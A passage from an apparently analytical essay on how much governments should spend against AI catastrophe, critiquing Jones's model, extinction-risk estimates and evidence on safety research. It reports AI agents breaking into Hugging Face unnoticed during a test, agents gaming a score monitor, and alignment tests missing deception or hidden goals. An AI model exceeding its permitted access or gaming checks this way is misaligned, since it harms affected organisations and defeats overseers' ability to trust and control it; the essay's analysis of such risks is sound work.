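Willingness to pay (WTP) to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 at the baseline. With ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, the left-hand side is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If only 10% of the risk is removable, WTP falls to 0.12 and the left-hand side to 0.6, so the best budget is zero. The left-hand side also falls to 0.6 if a year's GDP removes 10% of the removable risk instead of 50%, and to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1%. The best budget is zero in both cases.

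Recommended spending therefore depends heavily on how much of the risk can be removed. In the model, it is zero if 10% of the risk can be removed, and 5.9% of GDP a year, well over a trillion dollars, if 20% can be.

### Ten million simulations

Since nobody knows the right parameters, Jones also draws 10 million random sets of them from the ranges in the table and finds the best budget for each set.

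| Simulation | Mean budget, % of GDP a year | Draws calling for at least 1% | Draws calling for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8.1 | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4 | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Initial risk of up to 10% | 20.7 | 86.5% | 12.8% |

The 8.1% is about half of the 15.8% in the previous table, although the parameters have similar averages. This is because the 15.8% comes from one set of middling assumptions, while the 8.1% is an average over millions of sets, and for a third of those the best amount to spend is zero. The 8.3% in the previous table is a separate result, which comes from assuming a risk of 0.5% or a life worth $5 million.

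Jones's conclusion makes these figures easy to confuse. He describes the baseline assumptions about effectiveness, then gives the best budget as "more than 8% of GDP", which is true of 15.8% but sounds like the mean of the simulations.

Another problem with using the 8.1% is that it averages budgets that are each best for someone who knows which draw is true. A government doesn't know this and has to choose one budget for all of them. Jones's results show that the best single budget can differ from the average. Suppose the initial risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The best budgets for those two risks are 23.2% and zero, which average 11.6%. But the benefit of each dollar is proportional to the initial risk, so a government that doesn't know which risk is true should act as if it were 1%, and spend 15.8%.

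The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the removable share is equally likely to be 20% or zero, the average of the best budgets is about 3% of GDP. But the average removable share is 10%, and at that share the best budget in the model is zero.

### A check on the arithmetic

The baseline result fails a simple comparison of cost and benefit. Someone who gives up 15.8% of their income for ten years gives up 1.58 years' income in total. In return, their risk of death falls from 1% to 0.67%, or by 0.33 percentage points. Jones values their remaining life at about 120 years' income, so the reduction is worth

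0.0033 × 120 ≈ 0.4 years' income

The programme costs about four times as much as it is worth.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. To calculate the effect of spending, the model uses the whole ten-year period's income as its unit, which is why Jones enters one year's GDP as 1/T. For the value of life, the unit is a single year's income, which is how $10 million becomes 180. Measured in ten-year incomes, the 120 should be 12. WTP then falls from 0.6 to 0.06, and the test for spending nothing gives 0.3 instead of 3, so the best budget at the baseline is zero.

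Jones's own description of the baseline leads to the same conclusion without algebra. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction of 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 a person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. The first dollars spent reduce the risk somewhat more than the average dollar does, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

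With consistent units, spending is still worthwhile in only one of the twelve cases in the table, the one that counts one future generation. The best budget in that case falls from 29.5% of GDP a year to about 5%. In the main simulation, the best budget would be zero in roughly 85% of the draws, instead of 33%.

The 1.8% example also shrinks, because 1.8% of one year's consumption is a single payment of about $1,000 a person. Lashkari's slides show it as a single payment, 0.01 × $100,000, with question marks beside it. Spread over ten years, it is $100 a person a year, or $34 billion a year for the United States. That is far below 1% of GDP, but 3,400 times the current budget of the US government's centre for testing AI models.

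These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper, which was published as a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. In the chapter's abstract, Jones still concludes that most of the scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

### What survives the correction

AI safety can still be a good investment after the correction, because the baseline is cautious in other ways. It assumes a 1% risk, well below the median answers of 5% and 10% that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers. With consistent units and his other baseline assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year.

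Jones's assumption about effectiveness is also pessimistic for small budgets. He assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove a quarter of the risk, and that the first dollar does only about 1.4 times as much good as the average dollar of that $31 trillion. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley propose for AI would then lower the risk by about 1 in 900,000, far less than the 1 in 65,000 needed to break even. A neglected field could easily have some cheap ways to reduce the risk that nobody has tried yet, and Jones's formula barely allows for them.

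By August 2025, Jones was also making the smaller claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, or about $2,900 for each American. If a life is valued at $7.5 million, the spending breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, that means removing one twenty-fifth of it. Jones's baseline formula implies that $1 trillion would achieve only about a quarter of that reduction. Someone who thinks it could remove a tenth of the risk would have reason to approve the spending, but there is little evidence for either estimate.

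### How others received it

Economists mostly welcomed the paper. Chevalier calls its core message, that society should invest significantly against this threat, seemingly incontrovertible. She questions who would do the spending, which Jones doesn't specify, and whether any government has the political will for it. Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" but questions whether safety spending is separate from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies build AI. He adds that Jones's typical person decides how much to spend only once, at the start, whereas a real society could change its budget as it learned about the danger.

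The press focused on the size of Jones's numbers but reported different ones, so readers could come away with quite different ideas of what Jones had found. A New York Times article, republished by the Indian newspaper DT Next as *Future-proofing*, compared Jones's 1% of GDP, about $300 billion, with an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in the previous year. It said that spending at least 1% was justified in almost every scenario. That is true of the cases in which Jones changes one assumption at a time, but in the main simulation it is true in 65% of runs. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, gave the single-case results of 8.3%, 5.9% and 29.5% instead. Gans's *I think we will be ok* reported the conclusion as a willingness to pay $100 billion.

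In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) took the paper to show that spending was more than a thousand times too low and should be 1% to 8% of GDP. The 1% figure is a threshold that most of the paper's draws exceed, while the 8% figure is the mean of all the draws.

A commenter on the same post asked how much risk each dollar was supposed to remove, and worried that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. As evidence, the commenter noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Jones's model can't represent this possibility of harm, because more spending never raises the risk in his formula.

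In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't say exactly how much to spend, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026). He has suggested funding safety research with a tax on the chips that run AI systems, and setting up international controls like those on nuclear weapons.

Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Anthropic has a stake in how much governments spend on AI safety and how they regulate AI. But the paper predates the move, as Platypus Economics notes while disclosing a friendship with Jones.

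## How likely an AI catastrophe is

Whether it is worth spending anything to prevent an AI catastrophe can depend on how likely one is. In Jones's model, with its units corrected, the recommended spending is zero if the risk of extinction is 1%, and 8.3% of GDP a year if it is 5%. Published estimates of the risk range from well under 1% to 70%, but they rarely describe the same event over the same period.

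### The main estimates

In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. The AI figure is one person's judgment. Leigh cites the 1 in 6 figure in the lecture that the Australian Treasury published.

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 of them, collected in October 2023. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The next round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024. AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian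 outlet Portfolio.

The Forecasting Research Institute questions both experts and superforecasters. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* repeats this figure. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a different panel new questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers, which depend on how fast AI improves. AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 if progress is slow, and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid.

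The highest estimates come from people who work, or used to work, at AI companies. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, this was his own view, not Anthropic's, and he considers the risk from today's models low. Two higher figures in the table come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a sceptical essay by the mathematician Klainerman (2026). Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

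| Who, and when | Event | By when | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Within a century | 10% | Shulman and Thornley |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Same | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
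| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | About 3% | IDM |
| AI experts, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% | Lee |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% | Lee |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
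| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Death of all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% | Financial Express |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI, 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Within three years | Reportedly 70% | Klainerman |

### How far definitions and horizons explain the spread

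Estimates vary much less when they cover the same event and the same date. The experts in the 2022 tournament thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as extinction. In the 2026 panel, the probability by 2100 is 25 times the probability by 2030 if progress is slow, and 10 times if it is rapid.

A lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe changes the answer even more. The 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy was enough to count. Even allowing for that, the figures look high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel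 put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031 at no more than about 25%. The 18 risks overlap, which explains part of the difference.

People disagree widely even when they answer the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) points out that superforecasters and experts differ about tenfold. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Hubinger's estimate is also far from the 2026 panel's. If the risk the panel estimated under rapid progress rises evenly between 2030 and 2050, it reaches only about 2% by 2036, and that is for a much less severe event than the death of everyone.

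Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered nearly the same question as the researchers. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, probably in large part because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend an event about its dangers.

### How people arrive at a number

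Because there are no past cases to count, one way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to break it into steps and multiply their probabilities. Ord gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, for a total of 10%. Klainerman doubts that AI will be able to keep improving itself without people. Someone who shares that doubt might lower the chance of human-level AI to 5%, which reduces the total to 1%. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. Someone who therefore raises the chance of human-level AI by 2120 to 90% gets a total of 18%.

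We can split Ord's second step into four: developers give a system the wrong goal, testers miss it, nobody manages to stop the system, and humanity can't recover. The total stays at 10% if each of the four is about 67% likely. It falls to 3% if each is 50% likely, and rises to 20% if each is 80% likely. Few people could say with confidence whether such a step is 50% or 80% likely.

Longer chains tend to give lower answers, partly because people forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. If testers have missed a dangerous goal, for example, people are less likely to stop the system in time. A single chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes AI systems with the wrong goals from misuse, failures inside organisations, and reckless competition. Four independent routes with a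 3% chance each would give a total chance of about 11%.

They also insist that every step needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't show that the survivors, scattered around the world, would die too. The claim that people would be permanently disempowered needs a different argument, because they could lose control gradually while staying healthy and rich.

Survey respondents estimate the total probability directly rather than step by step, which makes their answers sensitive to wording. In 2023, the median answer was 5% when researchers were asked about extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advance. It was 10% when they were asked only about cases where humans fail to control advanced AI, although the broader question already includes those cases. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people tend to choose round numbers and the median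 jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents give at least 10%. Between 38% and 51% did so, depending on the wording. This probably also explains why the median for the broader question doubled by December 2024 while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Wording had a bigger effect on dates. The same researchers who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042 didn't expect it to be possible to automate every occupation until 2098.

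The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it assigned question wordings at random to check whether they affected the answers, and that it also asked every respondent a separate question about extremely bad outcomes. These measures address the wording but not refusals like Dietterich's. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the later survey responded. The sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

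Tournaments add an incentive to be accurate. Forecasters explain their reasoning, try to persuade one another, and get a score when the answer is known. A common score is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 30% scores 0.09, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, and a forecast of 0.001% scores practically zero. The last two forecasts differ a thousandfold, but their scores are so close that it would take a great many similar events to show which forecaster was right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on ordinary questions, which doesn't show that they can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.001% risk.

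Language models' estimates don't settle the question either. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, so they shouldn't be counted as the opinions of 241 more experts.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

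Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Some critics see that as a reason to keep such numbers out of policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. They wrote that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car crashes, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for asteroids. Extinction from AI has neither, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgment that nobody can check. They added that a democratic government shouldn't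 restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This last point is a stronger objection to a ban on AI development than to a research grant.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to expected-value calculations in general. They accept them for pandemics and reject extending them to existential risk from AI.

A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal is also sceptical of people who assign a probability to doom. Its authors have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, and they recommend examining how a disaster would happen before trusting precise-looking figures. They also think extinction is the wrong standard. They cite a 2025 RAND study which concluded that nuclear war could not cause extinction because there aren't enough warheads, although it could kill billions. They are right that a budget shouldn't depend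 on extinction alone. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, preventing 5 billion deaths has the same value whether or not the other 3 billion people would survive.

The usual reply is that setting a budget of zero also means assuming a probability. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, $10 billion of AI work pays for itself if it lowers the risk this decade by 1 in 65,000. If the work would remove 1% of whatever risk there is, anyone who rejects it on cost-benefit grounds is assuming that the risk this decade is below about 1 in 650. A critic may well believe that, but it is a claim about AI that needs evidence, and the unreliability of existing estimates doesn't show that the risk is low.

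This reply works only against people who want to spend nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor support some spending. They think it reasonable to believe that policymakers spend drastically too little on protecting society from AI's more familiar dangers, such as its use in cyberattacks, and they prefer measures that make society more resilient. Such measures can be worth their cost even if the chance of extinction is zero. But the value of research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people depends on how likely anyone is to build them.

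### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents.

People who worry about extinction see this as an early form of what they have long predicted. Humans set the agents' goal, and the agents pursued it illegally. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who heads a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, warns that people are giving AI more and more power as it automates the economy.

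Sceptics blame the agents' behaviour on bad testing. The Breakthrough Journal essay points out that OpenAI had switched off its normal safeguards, set the agents impossible tasks, and confined them poorly. It says that the agents used tactics that training had rewarded, and that nothing comparable has happened with commercially released models under reasonable safeguards. GZERO Media, a foreign affairs outlet, expects AI to cause crises that may kill people but won't end civilisation.

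Both readings fit the facts, so how much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely they would be if AI were on course to cause a catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks the incidents had a 90% chance of happening in that case and a 60% chance otherwise. They should then raise an initial estimate of 5% to about 7%. Someone who thinks careless testing would have produced the incidents in either case shouldn't change their estimate at all.

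The incidents show that AI systems can act against their developers' intentions without anyone noticing at first, which is evidence about the early steps in the chain. They are much weaker evidence about the later steps, since the agents didn't defeat a determined effort to stop them, let alone threaten humanity's survival. The sceptics' point about disabled safeguards is fair but only partly reassuring, because if a dangerous system ever gets loose, it could well do so during testing.

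### Deciding without a reliable probability

A government that can't settle on one probability still has to decide whether to spend the $10 billion. It can average the available estimates, or work out the break-even probability and judge whether the true one is likely to be higher. It can also choose the option whose worst case is least bad, or pay for better information first.

If an AI catastrophe would kill five people in nine, as Shulman and Thornley assume, the programme breaks even at the 1 in 650 probability given above, or about 0.15% over the decade. The 2026 panel's slow-progress figures imply a probability of roughly 0.4% by 2036, which is above that threshold. If a catastrophe would kill only one person in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.9%, and the programme would cost more than it is worth.

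To see how averaging works, take three estimates for the decade: Hubinger's 10%, the 1% that comes from spreading Ord's figure evenly, and a sceptic's 0.001%. Their average is 3.7%. On Shulman and Thornley's inputs, removing 1% of that risk is worth

3.67% × 1% × $646 trillion ≈ $237 billion

where $646 trillion is the value of avoiding a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain. The programme passes easily, but Hubinger's estimate accounts for nine-tenths of the benefit. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies the three estimates and takes the cube root, because it gives extreme answers less influence. That gives about 0.2% and a benefit of $14 billion, so the programme only just passes.

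The worst-case rule gives the opposite answer.

| | No catastrophe is coming | The programme would stop it | The programme would fail to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | $10 billion spent | $10 billion spent | Catastrophe, and $10 billion spent |
| Don't fund | No loss | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

The worst case is a catastrophe whether or not the programme is funded, but with funding, $10 billion has also been spent. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore mean rejecting the programme, along with any other safety measure that might fail. That seems absurd, and is a good reason not to use the rule in this form.

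A more sensible version of the cautious rule uses the highest credible probability instead of assuming the worst outcome. At Hubinger's 10%, the programme is worth up to $646 billion. Spending the $10 billion is justified under both this rule and the simple average, but if the same reduction in risk cost $300 billion, it would be justified only under the cautious rule. The cautious rule also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which estimates are credible. If Williams's 70% counts, the programme is worth about $4.5 trillion.

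Information is worth buying only if it could change the decision. At a cost of $10 billion, even fairly discouraging evidence might leave the average above break-even and the decision unchanged. At $300 billion, learning whether Hubinger or the sceptic is closer to the truth could prevent a very expensive mistake.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to gather such information, modelled on terrorism insurance. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Under the proposal, one team would write detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The teams would repeat the exercise regularly, since nobody has thought of all the ways AI could go wrong.

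Carpenter and colleagues think this would reduce overreaction as well as complacency, because a vague fear can look much less likely once someone has to spell out every step. But underwriters have no claims data for AI disasters. Their estimates would be most useful for the smaller disasters that might come first, while estimates for extinction would still rest largely on judgment.

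## How much risk the money removes

A government that knew the exact probability of an AI catastrophe would still need to know how much of that risk its spending would remove. In the test p × r × L > C, r is the share of the risk that a measure removes. If r is zero, the measure has no benefit, however large the risk is. So someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain and no research can prevent it has as little reason to fund safety research as someone who thinks the danger is negligible, though the pessimist may want to stop AI development altogether.

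Money can sometimes reduce a small risk by more than a large one. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is 10%, but no amount of money could remove more than a hundredth of it. Spending could then lower the chance by at most 0.1 percentage points. If money could halve a different risk of 0.4%, it would lower that risk by 0.2 points, twice as much. Even when money could remove a large share of a risk, the next dollar may remove almost none of it, because earlier spending has already paid for the best projects or nobody qualified is available to do the work.

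### What the main calculations assume

The table converts the main assumptions to the same budget of $10 billion.

| Calculation | Assumption | Fall in risk per $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | $400 billion removes 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 40,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, best guess | $400 billion removes 0.5 percentage points | 1 in 8,000 |
| Jones, baseline | A year's GDP removes 0.25 percentage points | About 1 in 900,000 |

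The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 100. They aren't strictly comparable, because most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package goes to pandemic measures. None of the figures is a measurement. Shulman and Thornley support theirs with a thought experiment, and Jones lets the share of risk that spending can remove range from 0% to 100%.

Other models calculate how much the money would have to lower the risk to be well spent, rather than estimate how much it does. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared work on existential risk with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. For someone who simply maximises expected value, funding this work is ten times as good as funding the charity if $1 billion lowers the risk by more than 0.015 percentage points, or about 1 in 6,700. If returns are constant, the threshold for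 $10 billion is 1 in 670, twelve times the effect in Shulman and Thornley's best guess.

Some models of training programmes avoid the problem by counting the extra years of useful research a programme produces. This is a sensible way to choose between two programmes, but someone still has to guess how much a year of research lowers the risk.

Asteroid defence depends less on guesses. Chevalier thinks a space agency with several years' warning may eventually be able to deflect an asteroid with near certainty. Engineers can check directly whether an asteroid has changed course, and the European probe Hera, launched in 2024, is meant to examine the one that NASA's DART spacecraft hit. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system capable of overpowering humanity, because a failed test could cause the catastrophe.

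### What safety research has achieved

Researchers can measure whether they have made today's AI systems better behaved. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this research. Most of the work used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three authors are based at Anthropic.

The researchers chose ten faults with public tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests). For each fault, five agents read the literature and proposed ways to retrain a small open model. The agents trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general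 abilities didn't count.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The research was cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour in fees, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Five agents working that long cost about $130, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

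This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Anthropic's most striking comparison, for deception, is also misleading. The agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, but the researchers' figure is the average of their proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

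Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this early version had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full safety training. This is encouraging because people may one day need weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the 65% comes from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing for.

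*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Its results and those above are some evidence against Jones's assumption that small budgets achieve almost nothing, at least for faults researchers already know how to test for.

### From better test scores to a lower risk of extinction

Closing 85% of the gap on deception in a small model may remove less than 1% of the extinction risk from deceptive AI. Chen and colleagues found that training against a single test gave improvements that didn't carry over to other tests. They didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training. Some dangerous faults may also be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them.

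Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises another problem, which is how safety research can keep up when AI models are already helping to build their successors. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. But some faults may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, so testing a fix for them would be much slower and more expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

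Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a test file in a way that lets the model recognize it is being tested for hidden goals.

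They also worry that many pieces of evidence can share the same flaw. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous goal. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If there is also a 5% chance that all five miss it because they rest on the same false assumption, the total chance is more than 1 in 20. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than 150. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but this one might come to light only after a company had released the system.

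In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of its models' recent security incidents and said that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It also found that biased reasoning, one of the underlying problems, had become less common in newer models, which it thinks is probably due to better training. Safety work therefore seems to have improved real products, but the tests meant to measure safety missed something important.

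### How much money the field can use

A large budget achieves little without enough people and computers to use it. Philanthropic funding is growing very fast. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and bringing people into the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which would be several times what the three government bodies in Britain, the United States and Europe spend.

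A little evidence suggests that returns didn't fall as funding grew. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team roughly tripled its staff and raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. A staff member judged that the impact per dollar stayed about the same, which suggests that a shortage of staff to assess proposals, rather than of good proposals, had limited the team's grants. But this is a funder's opinion of its own grants, and it doesn't show whether returns would fall at $1 billion a year.

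PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, expects a serious bottleneck in how much money the AI safety field can use well. The post models what would happen if Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation began to give away their wealth on a large scale. In the central scenario, $6.8 billion is available for AI safety in 2028, 31 times the 2025 level, but the field can use only $0.9 billion of it well. About $20 billion goes unused before the field catches up in 2033.

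The author calls this a scenario, not a forecast. The capacity figures are assumptions and may be too low. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more in 2026 than the whole field could use in 2028 under the model, although that funder defines the field more broadly. Still, a government that wanted to spend $10 billion over a decade would probably do better to start below $1 billion a year and increase spending gradually, unless it expected the danger to arrive within a few years.

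AI agents could ease the shortage of researchers, but they need computing power and someone has to check their work. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them. An automated monitor found cheating in 2.4% of them, mostly resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

### How the spending could fail or backfire

Companies would have done some of the work anyway. They have commercial reasons to fix sycophancy and jailbreaks, because customers and journalists notice them. If companies would have done 80% of what a government pays for, the programme achieves 20% of what it seems to. Public money is likely to add more when it pays for work on faults that customers don't notice, but progress on those faults is harder to measure.

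Safety research can also speed up AI development. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer, but it is also easier to sell and can take on harder tasks. If the research brings dangerous systems forward by a year, people have a year less to prepare. Funders can reduce this problem by favouring work that adds little to a model's abilities, such as testing for hidden goals or protecting models from theft. They can't avoid it entirely, because it is hard to know in advance what a discovery will be useful for.

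Safety research may lead developers to take more risks because they feel safer. Suppose it halves the chance that releasing a powerful system causes a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. If companies then release three such systems instead of one, the total risk rises to about 1.5%. Shulman and Thornley mention a related problem, the winner's curse. The developer most likely to release a dangerous system is the one that most underestimates the danger, so a falsely reassuring test could do a lot of harm. But safety research can also make developers more careful by revealing dangers they would otherwise have missed. Governments can set a maximum acceptable risk for each release, though that requires tests they can trust.

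Finally, a safety method can't prevent a catastrophe caused by a developer that doesn't use it. If six developers are equally likely to build the first dangerous system and four adopt the method, it can prevent at most two-thirds of the catastrophes. The true share is probably lower, because the developers that refuse are likely to be the careless ones. Developers are more likely to adopt a method if it is inexpensive. The winning solution for Opus 4.8 used only about 2,400 training examples, and Chen and colleagues have published their code. Free-riding discourages governments from paying for research, but once the research exists, every rival that copies a safety method makes everyone safer.

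### A $10 billion programme under three assumptions

To see how much the assumed returns matter, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe this decade is 1% and the catastrophe would kill five in nine people, or about 183 million Americans and 5 billion people worldwide. The first two rows of the table use invented returns, and the third uses Jones's baseline. None of the figures is discounted.

| Returns | Fall in risk | American lives saved | Cost per American life | Lives saved worldwide | Cost per life worldwide |
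|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: each $1 billion removes 1% of the original risk | 1 in 1,000 | 183,000 | $55,000 | 5 million | $2,000 |
| Diminishing: the first $1 billion removes 1%, and each further $1 billion half as much as the one before | 1 in 5,000 | 37,000 | $270,000 | 1 million | $10,000 |
| Very low: Jones's baseline | 1 in 900,000 | 200 | $49 million | 5,600 | $1.8 million |

If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, the programme is easily worth its cost in the first two cases, but not in the third if only American lives count. With diminishing returns, however, the last dollars save fewer lives than the average dollar. The ninth $1 billion costs about $14 million per American life saved, so it is only just worth spending. The tenth costs $28 million per life, so the government should not spend it.

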